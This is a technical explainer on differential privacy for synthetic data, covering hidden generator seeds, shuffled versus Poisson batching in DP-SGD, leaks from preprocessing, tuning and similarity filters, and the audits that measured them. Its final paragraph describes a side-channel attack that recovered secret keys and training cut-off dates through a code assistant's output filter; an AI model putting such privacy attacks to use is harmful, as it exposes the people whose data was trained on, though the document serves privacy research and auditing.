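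Hiding a model's parameters may give no extra privacy if an attacker can choose the generator's seed. Suppose a model has two parameters, which are (5, 0) when fitted without Alice's record and (6, 0) with it. An attacker who has the noisy parameters must tell a mean of 5 from a mean of 6 with noise of 1, since the second parameter reveals nothing. An attacker who can only query the generator sends the seed (1, 0). The output is the first parameter, noise included, so this attacker has the same information about Alice. With the seed (0, 1), the output would reveal nothing about her.

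In larger models, one output can sometimes leak less than the whole model. If Alice's record changes the parameters equally in four independent directions, even the most revealing seed shows a change only half as large as the total. But Pierquin and colleagues prove that for every seed, a single output leaks as much as the whole model on some neighbouring datasets. They call these datasets pathological, but a differential privacy guarantee has to cover them too.

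They also studied noisy gradient descent, a version of DP-SGD that uses all the records at every step and, in their analysis, does not clip gradients. If it runs until the parameters settle, and the two datasets differ only in the label of one record, the attacker can always find a seed that gives the full leakage. Changing one label moves the parameters in only one direction, so one well-chosen seed can capture the whole change.

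This result is relevant to any service that lets customers choose the generator's input. It also applies if a hospital publishes its random seeds so that others can reproduce the table, because the proof covers any seed the attacker knows. To benefit from hidden seeds, the hospital would have to keep them secret permanently.

### When the seeds are random and secret

Now suppose the hospital draws the seed from a standard Gaussian distribution, keeps it secret and publishes a record with a single number. The average output is zero whatever the parameters are, so Alice's record can only change how widely the output varies. For a wide model, the output is close to a Gaussian with variance d + ‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector of fitted parameters before noise is added.

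For example, let d = 100 and suppose Alice's record increases the length of the fitted parameters from 10 to 11. The standard deviation of the output rises from 14.1 to 14.9, and an attacker who sees a single output can barely tell which of the two is correct. An attacker with the whole model would have to detect a shift of 1 in noise of 1, which is much easier.

For the Gaussians that the outputs approach, Pierquin and colleagues calculate that the worst-case Rényi divergence is about 1/(2d) of the divergence for the whole model. With d = 100, that is 0.5%. If the hospital publishes l records with n numbers each, the ratio is at most about

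nl / (2(d − n)).

With d = 1,000 and n = 10, this is 5% for 10 records and reaches 100% at 198. The privacy loss grows with the number of records, as it would if each record came from a separate computation on the data.

These ratios are not a privacy guarantee, because the real outputs are only approximately Gaussian. Pierquin and colleagues bound the error of this approximation only in total variation distance, by a constant divided by d for a single number and by a constant times n√(l/(d − n)) in general. But Rényi divergence is very sensitive to rare outputs. It is infinite if one distribution sometimes produces an output that is impossible under the other, even when the two are extremely close in total variation.

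Converting the result to (ε, δ)-DP does not solve the problem, because the approximation error becomes part of δ. For one record with ten numbers, keeping δ below 1 in 100,000 would require a model width of more than a trillion, ignoring constants. For a single number, a width of about 100,000 would be enough.

Pierquin and colleagues also estimated the Rényi loss numerically by combining their bound with the post-processing bound. The estimate fell roughly in proportion to 1/d for one number and 1/√d for ten, but they had to set an unknown constant in the theorem to 1. A second paper, *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026), identified another weakness of the earlier result. If the model already has a strong privacy guarantee, the approximation error can be larger than the leakage, and the theorem then offers no improvement.

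### Publishing without limit

The 2026 paper proved that, for linear generators, the benefit of hidden seeds does not disappear as the hospital publishes more records. The 2025 analysis had suggested that it would, because an attacker with unlimited samples could work out the model.

The reason is easiest to see when each record is a single number. For fixed parameters V, every sample comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance ‖V‖², the squared length of V. Someone with unlimited samples could learn this variance exactly, and therefore the length of V, but not its direction. For example, the parameters (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, so they produce the same distribution.

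The amplification depends on how Alice's record changes the parameter vector. If the record moves the vector from (5, 0) to (6, 0), the vector gets longer, and this can show in the samples. If the record moves it from (5, 0) to about (4.9, 1.0), the vector also moves a distance of 1 but stays the same length. An attacker who has the model can detect both changes equally well, but one who has only samples can barely detect the second.

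For records with several numbers, unlimited samples reveal the covariance matrix of the outputs. This matrix determines the lengths of the parameter vectors for the output numbers and the angles between them, but not their overall orientation. Anyone who knows the matrix can generate unlimited samples, so by post-processing, a table of any size leaks no more than the matrix does. Pierquin and colleagues prove that the leakage approaches this limit as the table grows. A bound on the leakage from the matrix therefore covers a table of any size, and it can be stronger than the guarantee for the model.

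The improvement shrinks toward zero as the parameters grow, so it disappears if they can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the fitted parameters are (1,000, 0) without Alice's record and (1,001, 0) with it. Noise in the second parameter barely affects the length of the parameter vector. The length is therefore close to 1,000 or 1,001 plus noise of about 1 from the first parameter, and it reveals nearly as much about Alice as the whole model does.

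The bound therefore depends on R, the largest length that the fitted parameters can have, in units of the noise. When Alice's record has only a small effect on the parameters, Pierquin and colleagues prove that the Rényi loss from unlimited samples is at most about

2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

of the loss from publishing the model. The table shows this ratio for several widths.

| Width d | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
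|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.9996 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.95 |

Hidden seeds help most, and the ratios are lowest, when the noise in a generator's parameters outweighs what it has learned. With single-number records, the fitted parameters contribute at most R² to the variance of the output, and the noise contributes about d. When d = 10 and R = 1, at least 91% of the variance comes from noise, so the synthetic data would be of little use. When R = 10, the noise share can be as low as 9%, but the privacy loss falls by only 4%. To halve the Rényi loss, the noise must account for about two thirds of the variance.

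The ratio also holds only in the limit, as the effect of one record on the parameters shrinks to zero. For any fixed effect, the theorem includes an error term of unknown size. Pierquin and colleagues have a second theorem without this term, but it is much weaker. Suppose one record can move the parameters by 0.1, at Rényi order 2 with R = 1. The second theorem then improves on post-processing only if the width is above about 800, whereas the approximate ratio gives a reduction of more than 80% at a width of 10. Pierquin and colleagues do not expect the second theorem to be the best possible. In their numerical estimates, the approximate ratio was accurate for effects smaller than 1, and the leakage levelled off quickly as the number of samples grew.

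A hospital could use the second theorem only if it could guarantee a value of R for every possible dataset. Regularised linear regression provides one automatically. Otherwise, the training program can force the parameters back into a bounded region, as in the results on hidden training steps. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, usually keeps them small but does not by itself provide a known limit.

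### An audit of private autoencoders

Pierquin and colleagues also tested whether neural networks behave similarly. They trained small variational autoencoders with DP-SGD on two neighbouring datasets of four records, each with three binary values. One dataset had one record of (1, 1, 1) and three of (0, 0, 0), and the other had two of each. The attacker received a synthetic table and had to determine which dataset the generator was trained on.

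The attack came from earlier work by Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro. It learns from the output of shadow models, which are generators that the attacker trains on known data. The team used 3,000 shadow models to train the attack, 1,000 to validate it and 1,000 to test it. Only eight records are possible, so eight counts summarise a whole table, and the attack can get close to the best possible result.

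They measured success by the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. As the tables grew from 10 to 1,000 records, the AUC soon levelled off. Seeds ranged from 4 to 128 numbers, and the AUC levelled off at a lower value for generators with longer seeds. Both results match the pattern for linear generators, although they did not limit the size of the weights as the theory requires.

The audit does not show that hiding the weights caused this pattern. Training used all four records in each of 50 steps, with a noise multiplier of 1. Since one record replaces another, standard accounting gives μ = 2√50, or about 14, which allows an AUC of almost 1. An attack can fall short of such a weak limit for many reasons. For example, the intermediate models were also hidden, and the real gradients may have revealed less than the worst case allows. An equally strong attack on the weights of the same generators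 would help separate these explanations. Generators with longer seeds also have more parameters and therefore more total noise, so they may have learned less about the data.

### What a publisher can claim for a neural network

The theorems do not directly cover a generator trained with DP-SGD, for two reasons. DP-SGD adds noise throughout training, so the final parameters are not simply a fixed list plus Gaussian noise. A neural network is also nonlinear, so the distribution of its output may reveal much more about its parameters than their lengths and angles.

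Pierquin and colleagues suggest some ways to close these gaps. If a generator's first layer is linear and only that layer depends on private data, the remaining layers are post-processing, so the results for linear generators still apply. A hospital could in principle take a generator pretrained on public data and fit only its first layer privately, but it would have to add noise as the theorem assumes. They also suggest treating the network as approximately linear when the seeds vary little. They show that the output of a simple two-layer network is then close to that of a linear generator, but they measure closeness by Wasserstein distance, which does not control rare outputs well enough to bound the Rényi divergence.

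For now, the hospital should report the ε and δ that its privacy accountant computed for training, and apply them unchanged to the synthetic table. It can add that withholding the weights and seeds rules out attacks that need them. It cannot multiply its ε by 1/(2d) or any other ratio from the linear theory.

Even if someone proves a theorem for neural networks, a lower ε for the table would depend on the weights staying secret. If someone stole the model, or the hospital published it years later, the ε from training would still hold, but the lower ε would no longer apply, even to people whose data had appeared only in the original table.

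## Does the reported epsilon describe the training that was run?

A privacy accountant computes ε from a description of the training run, so ε is wrong if the description is wrong. The most common mismatch is in how the program forms batches. Accountants normally assume Poisson subsampling, in which records enter each batch independently. Most training code instead shuffles the records and cuts them into batches of equal size. Shuffling is much easier to run because picking out random records is slow when the data do not fit in memory, and hardware and compilers work best with batches of equal size. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, write that most practical implementations still shuffle while reporting ε as if they had used Poisson subsampling.

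### Why shuffling can leak more

Shuffling limits each record to exactly one use per epoch, whereas Poisson subsampling may use Alice's record three times. But shuffling also makes the batches depend on each other, and makes Alice's presence in a batch depend on who else is in it. If every batch has 100 places and the attacker can tell that one batch holds only 99 of the other patients, the last place must be Alice's. With Poisson subsampling, knowing which other patients are in a batch doesn't help the attacker work out whether she is there too.

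The attacker doesn't need a list of the names in each batch, because the noisy sums can reveal which batch has Alice's place. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Removing a record would make the batches unequal, so the two neighbouring datasets differ in whether one place holds Alice's record or a blank with a gradient of zero. (For Poisson subsampling, this "zero-out" definition gives the same ε as adding or removing a record.) Suppose every other patient's clipped gradient is −1 and Alice's is +1. With batches of 100, the batch with her place in it sums to −98 if she is in the data and −99 if the place is blank. All the other batches sum to −100. If the noise is small, the attacker can find her batch in both cases and ignore the rest, so most of the privacy amplification from hiding it is lost.

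For one epoch of 10,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Chua and colleagues found that ε is below 1.96 with Poisson subsampling but above 10.99 with shuffling. Under the belief limits for pure DP, an attacker who starts at 50% could reach 88% in the first case and 99.998% in the second. Shuffling added almost no protection here over processing the records in a fixed, publicly known order, which gives an ε of 11.00. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, ε is small in both cases, but it is still more than eight times as large with shuffling (above 0.26) as with Poisson subsampling (below 0.031).

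When ε is large enough, Poisson subsampling has a weaker guarantee than shuffling, because it can use a record several times in one epoch. But at the small values of ε that publishers want to report, using the Poisson ε for shuffled training usually makes the training look more private than it was.

*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to several epochs and found that the gap remains even if the program reshuffles the data every epoch. It also found that, in many settings, the best general upper bounds for shuffling were no better than the bound for a fixed order.

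A hospital that has already trained with shuffled batches can still report the fixed-order value, because shuffling never leaks more than a fixed order. The fixed-order analysis treats each record as being in one known batch per epoch, so E epochs satisfy Gaussian DP with μ = √E/σ. For the earlier example of 100 epochs with σ = 4, this gives an ε of about 13, the same as if the hospital had used Poisson subsampling and published its sampling log. The true ε may be well below 13, but the hospital has no tight accountant to prove it.

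### What audits of shuffled training found

The gap appears in real training as well as in the artificial case with gradients of −1 and +1. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited the privacy of shuffled DP-SGD. In one audit, they trained a small image classifier on pictures of clothing with a claimed ε of 1.0. With batches of 100, their attack showed that the real ε was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the lower bound was 0.96, which is consistent with the claim. Across their experiments, the leakage was up to four times the reported ε.

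Some programs do not shuffle properly. Annamalai and colleagues audited two variants: partial shuffling, which never mixes the whole dataset, and "batch-then-shuffle", which cuts the data into batches first and only shuffles their order. For a claimed ε of 0.1, they measured 0.29 and 1.00 respectively. They found these variants in 2.6% of the public repositories they examined, all for non-private training.

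Partial shuffles often come from using a buffer smaller than the dataset. The program picks a random record from the buffer, replaces it with the next one in the file, and repeats. With a buffer of 10,000 records, the record in position 500,000 of the file cannot be among the first 490,000 picked. An attacker who knows the order of the file, for example because the hospital sorts it by admission date, can then rule out most of the batches for a given patient.

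Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps often appear only with small batches and strong attackers. A hospital that trained its generator on shuffled batches of several thousand should therefore not assume that the generator leaks four times its reported ε, but it can't present the reported ε as a proven guarantee either.

### Real Poisson batches

The most direct remedy is to use the Poisson subsampling that the accountant assumes. Opacus, a library for private training in PyTorch, offers it, but only in a form suited to datasets that allow fast random access. For larger datasets, Chua and colleagues assign records to batches in advance, spreading the work over many machines. They also set a maximum batch size B. The program drops records at random from batches that exceed B and pads smaller ones to B with blank records.

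The cap slightly changes the algorithm, and their analysis covers the change by adding

T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[batch size > B]

to δ, where T is the number of steps. Suppose the hospital has 60,000 records, an average batch of 600 and 10,000 steps, with ε = 1.26. A cap of 750 would add about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is six times a δ of 10⁻⁵. A cap of 800 adds only about 10⁻¹⁰. The cost is computing time, because each step now processes 800 places instead of an average of 600.

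Using Poisson subsampling instead of shuffling hardly reduces the model's quality. Chua and colleagues trained models to predict ad clicks on about 46 million examples. With the same noise, private models trained on Poisson and shuffled batches performed about equally well. When each sampler's noise was set to reach the same ε, Poisson subsampling did better at small ε, even though they used an optimistic estimate of the noise that shuffling needs. Poisson subsampling achieved these results although one epoch of it leaves out about 37% of the records.

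The standard analysis also requires the batch sizes to stay secret. This is easy for one hospital training on its own machines, but harder if several hospitals send their gradients to a shared server, which can count the messages. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) solves this by adding a random number of blank records to every batch. A batch without Alice's record could then have the same count as one with it, if it had one more blank.

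Their method also helps with capped batches. Without the blanks, removing Alice from a full batch makes room for another patient, so the sum can shift by two gradients. With them, the analysis can treat a blank as taking her place, so the sum shifts by only one. In their tests, ε rose by less than 1% when the average number of blanks equalled the standard deviation of the batch size and the distribution of blanks was well chosen. For batches of 600, that is about 24 blanks.

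### Balls-and-bins and random allocation

Another remedy is balls-and-bins sampling, which keeps the convenience of shuffling but assigns each record to one of the epoch's batches at random, independently of the other records. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* that its privacy guarantee is never weaker than that of shuffling. In the practical settings they tested, the guarantee was about as strong as that of Poisson subsampling or stronger.

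Existing code needs only a small change. The program shuffles the records as before, but cuts them into batches of random size. For n records and T batches, it draws the first batch's size from a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1/T. For the second batch, the number of trials is the number of remaining records and the probability is 1/(T − 1), and so on.

Random allocation uses each record in k randomly chosen steps out of t, and balls-and-bins is the case k = 1. For a run of 100 epochs with 100 steps each, the hospital could make a fresh allocation every epoch or choose 100 of the 10,000 steps for each record at the start. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) points out that these are different algorithms, because the second may skip a record in some epochs and use it twice in others. The accountant has to match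 the algorithm the hospital used.

| Sampler | Uses of a record per epoch | Batch size | Privacy accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Exactly 1 | Fixed | No tight upper bound |
| Poisson | 0, 1 or more | Varies | Tight and widely available |
| Balls-and-bins | Exactly 1 | Varies | Numerical, more recent |

The main drawback of balls-and-bins used to be the accounting. Chua and colleagues could only estimate δ by simulation, with a small chance that their upper bound was wrong. Feldman and Shenfeld have since developed an accountant based on privacy loss distributions, but it still takes more computation than accounting for Poisson subsampling, where the privacy losses of separate steps add up. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) addresses this extra computation, and reports that random allocation gives a better trade-off between privacy and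 usefulness than Poisson subsampling in the applications it considers.

### A minimum amount of noise

Even with the right accountant, DP-SGD needs a certain amount of noise to give a strong guarantee. Ertan and van Dijk derived a simple formula for this amount in January 2026. They describe privacy with the trade-off function, a curve that shows the lowest false-negative rate an attacker can reach at each false-positive rate. Random guessing gives a straight line because the two rates always add up to 1. The greatest distance between the curve and this line, κ, is 0 for perfect privacy and 0.71 for an attacker who never makes a mistake.

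For one epoch of M updates with shuffled batches, they prove that

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

With M = 1,000, either the noise multiplier is at least 0.27 or the curve lies at least 0.32 from random guessing. In the second case, some attack has error rates that add up to about 0.55 or less.

The proof uses an attacker who knows everyone else's gradients and subtracts them from each update. If Alice is in the data, this leaves only noise in 999 updates and noise plus her gradient in one. The attacker measures each remainder in the direction of her gradient, and guesses that she is in the data if the largest value exceeds the clipping norm. At σ = 0.27, noise alone causes a false alarm about 10% of the time. If she is in the data and her gradient is as long as clipping allows, the attacker detects her about 55% of the time.

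With more updates, noise alone is more likely to produce a large value, which helps to hide Alice. But the minimum σ falls very slowly, from 0.24 for 5,000 updates to 0.17 for 23 million. Poisson subsampling has the same threshold for σ, but when σ is below it, the distance is multiplied by 1 − 1/e, which gives 0.20 for M = 1,000. The distance is smaller because Poisson subsampling may never select Alice's record.

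Meeting the threshold is necessary for strong privacy but far from sufficient. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the threshold is 0.29, and Ertan and van Dijk report that ε at that noise level is at least 19.5 after one epoch and 103.7 after ten. A publisher aiming for an ε below 10 over several epochs would need much more noise anyway, so the theorem changes little for such a run.

They also argue that even the minimum noise makes models much less accurate. In their tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy after ten epochs fell from 80.1% to 40.4% with batches of 128, but only from 70.5% to 59.8% with batches of 512, so the drop in accuracy depends heavily on the training settings.

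The theorem limits what DP-SGD can guarantee against a worst-case attacker, who sees all M updates and knows everyone else's gradients. Someone who holds only the hospital's synthetic table sees none of the updates, so they cannot run the test. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that whoever trains a model can often rule out stronger attackers by computing the gradients privately and not publishing intermediate models. This makes attacks harder but does not lower the ε that the hospital can prove for a neural network.

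### Arithmetic and random numbers

The proofs for DP-SGD use exact Gaussian noise, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision, which leaves gaps between the values the noise can take. Rounding can then make some noisy sums possible with Alice's record but impossible without it. An attacker who saw such a sum exactly would know that she was in the data, whatever the reported ε. Safer implementations round the gradients to a fixed grid and add noise designed for that grid, with a proof that covers the rounding. The risk is greatest when an attacker sees the exact noisy gradients, which a synthetic table reveals only indirectly, if at all.

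The noise must also be unpredictable. Programs produce it with a random number generator that starts from a number called a seed, which is separate from the seeds that the trained generator turns into records. Anyone who knows this number and the software can reproduce the noise and the batches. Researchers often publish it so that others can repeat their experiments, but doing so after private training would void the guarantee. Even a secret seed is unsafe if it is short, because an attacker who sees the noisy gradients could try all of the about 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit seed. The hospital should use a cryptographic random number generator with a long, truly random seed and delete that seed after training.

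### What a privacy statement should include

A bare "ε = 1.26" does not tell readers whether the hospital used Poisson subsampling, as the calculation assumes, or shuffled batches, for which it could prove only about 13. The statement should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation and see what it assumes. It should also describe the code that ran, since an ordinary coding error can invalidate the guarantee too. For the 60,000 patient records, a complete statement might look like this:

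| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | ε = 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵, plus the full curve of ε and δ |
| Privacy unit and neighbouring datasets | One patient's record, added or removed |
| Size and length of training | 60,000 records, average batch of 600, 10,000 steps |
| Clipping and noise | Each record's gradient clipped separately, noise multiplier of 4 |
| Batches | Poisson subsampling, capped at 800 and filled with blank records |
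| Accountant | Moments accountant for Poisson subsampling, with the software version and the allowance for the cap |
| What must stay secret | Who was in each batch, batch sizes, exact gradients and random numbers |
| Noise generation | Cryptographic generator, starting value deleted, numerical precision stated |
| Other uses of the private data | Preprocessing and tuning, with their privacy costs |

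## Which steps outside training also use up privacy?

A privacy accountant for DP-SGD counts only the training steps. The hospital also uses patient records to prepare the data, choose the training settings and check the synthetic table. If the hospital leaves these uses out of the privacy calculation, the reported ε does not cover the release.

A step uses up no privacy if it changes each record by a fixed rule that ignores all other records, such as converting pounds to kilograms. Two neighbouring datasets still differ in at most one record afterwards, so the guarantee for training carries over unchanged. A step that depends on several records at once, such as finding the oldest patient's age, needs its own DP algorithm, and its privacy loss adds to the total. Under Gaussian DP, steps with parameters μ₁ to μ_k together have μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_k²).

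### Column ranges, categories and bins

Before training on a table, the program usually scales each numerical column, for example so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. After sampling, it converts the synthetic values back. If it takes these two values from the patient records, the oldest patient's exact age becomes the upper limit for synthetic ages, no matter how much noise DP-SGD adds.

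Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, measured this leak on a dataset of 4,898 wines with 11 chemical measurements each. Their target was a wine with values of 289 and 440 in two columns where no other wine exceeded 146.5 and 366.5. They trained 200 generators with this wine in the data and 200 without it, then tried to tell the two groups apart using simple statistics of the synthetic columns, such as the maximum and the mean. The generators were PrivBayes and MST, which use noisy counts instead of DP-SGD, and the privacy budget for the model was ε = 1.

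When the program read the ranges from the data, the attack was almost always right. The bins for the second column reached 440 only if the target wine was in the data, and this showed in the synthetic values. When the ranges came from outside or from a DP algorithm, the attack did no better than guessing in all but one of the combinations tested. It also failed against a wine that was unusual but inside the range of the others. Much of the leakage this attack found in earlier studies may therefore have come from the ranges and not from the generators.

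The attack still failed when preprocessing and the model each had ε = 100. This does not show that 100 is safe, because the result comes from a single attack on one small dataset, and differential privacy guarantees almost nothing at an ε that large.

A hospital can set the ranges without using up any privacy by taking them from a public codebook or from medical knowledge. Otherwise, it can estimate them privately. A common method counts the values between successive powers of two, adds noise to the counts, and sets the range to run from the lowest to the highest interval whose noisy count passes a threshold. If one patient stayed for 700 days and nobody else for more than 100, the interval from 512 to 1,024 has a count of 1, which the noise hides. The range would then probably end at 128 days, and the program would treat the 700-day stay as 128 days.

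A list of categories can leak private information in the same way. If the program lists every operation that occurs in the records, an operation that only one patient had can reveal that patient. The private version adds noise to each operation's count and keeps only the operations whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. The threshold is necessary because an operation can enter the list only if someone had it, and δ has to cover the small chance that an operation with a single patient exceeds the threshold.

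Many generators for tables also need numerical columns cut into bins. Bins of equal width use up no privacy once the range is known, but bins that follow the data do. One data-dependent method, PrivTree, keeps splitting an interval while its noisy count is high enough, so crowded parts of the range get finer bins. Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Discrete*, compared PrivTree with three other methods on six types of generator. Finding the ranges privately lowered the usefulness of the data by about 4% on average and reduced the success of an attack from 100% to about 50%. Choosing a good binning method and number of bins improved usefulness by almost 30% on average over the usual default.

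Software does not always handle these steps correctly. Mahiou, Dizche and colleagues (2025), in *dpmm*, audited several libraries for private synthetic tables with a stated ε of 1. The audit found a real ε far above 1 for two of them, OpenDP's and synthcity, mainly because users could not supply the ranges and categories themselves. The team's own library, dpmm, accepts them as input. If the user does not have them, dpmm spends half of a separate preprocessing budget on finding numerical ranges and half on bins. This budget was 0.1 out of a total ε of 1 in the team's comparison of usefulness.

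### Tokenizers, duplicates and outliers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, using a vocabulary of strings that occur often in some collection of text. A tokenizer built on clinical notes could therefore contain a name repeated throughout one patient's file. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, point out that GPT-2's vocabulary includes the usernames of individual Reddit users. They also recovered that vocabulary using only queries to the model, about 820 million of them, so keeping the tokenizer secret is not a reliable protection if outsiders can query the model. A hospital that fine-tunes a public language model can keep the model's existing tokenizer, which was not built from the hospital's notes.

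Removing duplicates helps privacy in ordinary training, because models memorise repeated records more readily. But it can weaken the privacy guarantee of DP-SGD, because whether a record stays depends on which other records are present. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 by adding 256 images, each similar enough to a target image to count as its duplicate but not similar enough to one another. Deduplication removes the added images if the target is in the data and keeps them if it is not. DP-SGD then receives two datasets that differ in 256 images, although the original datasets differed in only one.

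| Epsilon from the accountant | Lowest real epsilon consistent with the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

A DP guarantee has to hold for every dataset, including one that somebody has tampered with, even though an outsider could rarely plant 256 records in a hospital's database. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates from large collections scraped from the web, because leaving them in is riskier in practice. The hospital can safely merge repeated entries for the same patient if the privacy unit is the patient, since each merge then uses only one patient's data.

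Outlier removal has the same weakness. If the program deletes everyone more than three standard deviations from the mean, one extreme patient can shift the mean and standard deviation enough to change which other patients are removed. A fixed rule, such as deleting any body temperature above 45 °C, avoids this.

Filling in missing values with a column's mean makes every filled record depend slightly on each patient's data. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) calculates how much such steps weaken the privacy guarantee of the training that follows. The guarantee weakens only slightly for well-behaved datasets, but it can weaken greatly if most values are missing or nearly all records are duplicates. Because the calculation depends on properties of the private data, the paper adds a private test for the required property to get a guarantee that holds for every dataset.

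### Training statistics and hyperparameters

During training, staff usually want to watch the model's accuracy, and this also comes from patient records. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*, show how to count such statistics together with the gradients. If each step publishes several noisy sums over the same batch, with noise multipliers σ₁ to σ_k, the accountant can treat them as one sum with

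σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²).

Suppose the hospital trains with a noise multiplier of 4 and batches of about 600. It also publishes the number of correct predictions in each batch, after adding noise with a standard deviation of 20. The published counts give the accuracy to within about 3 percentage points and lower the effective noise multiplier only from 4 to 3.92. McMahan and colleagues recommend that the program keep a ledger of every sampling event and noisy sum, so that a privacy accountant can later compute the total privacy loss.

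Tuning hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, clipping norm and batch size, uses up more privacy. The hospital might train 20 generators with different settings, test each on real patients and publish the best. Even if it deletes the other 19, its choice depended on all 20. *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization* (Sopa, 2025) notes that the selected settings alone can reveal private information.

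In a simplified example, a hospital trains 20 generators and publishes the best one. Each run, including its test, satisfies pure DP with ε = 1, and produces a good generator with probability 73% if Alice is in the data and 27% if she is not. If the published generator is poor, all 20 must have been poor, which is e²⁰ times as likely without Alice as with her. Publishing only the best run therefore has a total ε of 20, the same as under basic composition.

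The remedy is to make the number of runs random and keep it secret. A poor result may then mean only that there were few runs. If the hospital stops after each run with probability 5%, it still trains 20 generators on average, but ε in this example falls to 1.9. Liu and Talwar proved in 2019 that the ε of this kind of random search is at most three times that of a single run, as *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) summarises. Papernot and Steinke later extended the method to other distributions of the number of runs. According to *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025), the privacy loss of their version grows only with the logarithm of the number of repetitions.

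Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, present a method for publishers who need a certain accuracy and want to use as little privacy budget as possible to reach it. The method tries a sequence of private models and at most doubles the original privacy budget. It can also select the hyperparameters, including the budget itself, without using more privacy budget. The guarantee is "ex-post", meaning the final ε depends on the result, so the publisher cannot state it in advance.

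*Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) points out that these methods return a good model but do not necessarily identify the best settings. A hospital that wants to reuse settings for later models may need a different method, such as Sopa's, which searches for good settings directly using noisy estimates of the direction in which the test score improves.

A simpler approach is to count every run against the privacy budget. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (October 2026) reserved half of the total μ for choosing a learning rate from a small grid. Because the squares of the μ values add up, the final training run could still have 87% of the total μ. But the reserved half has to cover every candidate, so with five learning rates, each would get only about 22% of the total μ. Each candidate's training and test would then be noisy, making the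 choice less reliable.

If a public dataset or synthetic data from an earlier private release is similar enough to the private data, tuning on it avoids the privacy loss. Another option is to use an algorithm with fewer settings to tune. Automatic clipping, for example, removes the need to choose a clipping norm, and *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* aims to do the same for the learning rate.

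### Labels and prompts

Many generators take a label or an instruction as part of their input. A researcher can ask for 10,000 synthetic patients with diabetes without further privacy loss, because the request does not depend on the patient records. If the hospital instead copies the number of patients with each diagnosis from its files, it releases private data a second time.

The usual solution is to add noise to the counts. If each patient has one main diagnosis, adding or removing a patient changes one count by 1, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives μ = 0.1. Diagnoses with thousands of patients keep almost the right share, while the count for a diagnosis with three patients is mostly noise. The hospital could instead use national statistics or generate equal numbers of records for every diagnosis, and neither uses up any privacy.

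Using real records as prompts is more dangerous. Ponomareva and colleagues mention asking a language model for more documents like a given text. If that text is Alice's clinical note, the model can repeat parts of it, even if DP-SGD protected every note in its training data, because the training guarantee does not cover prompts. To keep the guarantee, the hospital has to write its prompts without looking at the notes or generate them with DP, as Hu and colleagues do with their synthetic rows of attributes.

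### Filters and similarity scores

After sampling, the hospital may want to check that no synthetic patient is too close to a real one. A typical test measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record, then compares these distances with the same distances for real patients left out of training. The synthetic table passes if its closest records are no closer to the training data than the closest left-out patients are. Some products also delete the synthetic records that are too close.

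The hospital has to read the patient records again to calculate these distances, so the test is not post-processing. It also adds no noise to hide any effect that one patient's record has on the score or on which synthetic records survive. A filter can make unusual patients easier to find. The generator would occasionally produce records close to Alice's, but the filter removes them, and in a large enough sample the gap reveals where her record is. If no other patient is similar to her, only her record can explain the gap.

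Attacks have exploited both similarity scores and similarity filters. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) used the scores to identify training records and to reconstruct most of the outliers in several datasets. Training the generators with DP did not stop the reconstruction, because the information came from the scores. All 12 companies they examined used at least one similarity test or filter, and seven also offered DP training.

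Adding noise to the scores would restore the guarantee, but every newly tested table would add to the privacy loss. The increase is small for a hospital that publishes one table. For example, a test with μ = 0.1 after training with μ = 0.3 gives a total μ of 0.32. A product that offers unlimited tables would eventually exhaust any privacy budget. Publishing only whether a table passed is not safe either, since an attacker could still learn from many such answers.

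A panel of 13 privacy specialists also agreed that similarity scores should not be used on their own to report the privacy of synthetic data (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025, *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*).

Language models have a similar problem with filters that block any output matching the training text. When the model produces a passage, an observer knows that the passage was not in the training data, and a refusal suggests that it was. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to estimate that the training data of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, ended in October 2021. In a simulation, they put 1,000 secret keys in a filter's list without training the model on them. They still recovered about 90% of the keys through the filter, so even perfectly private training could not have protected them.

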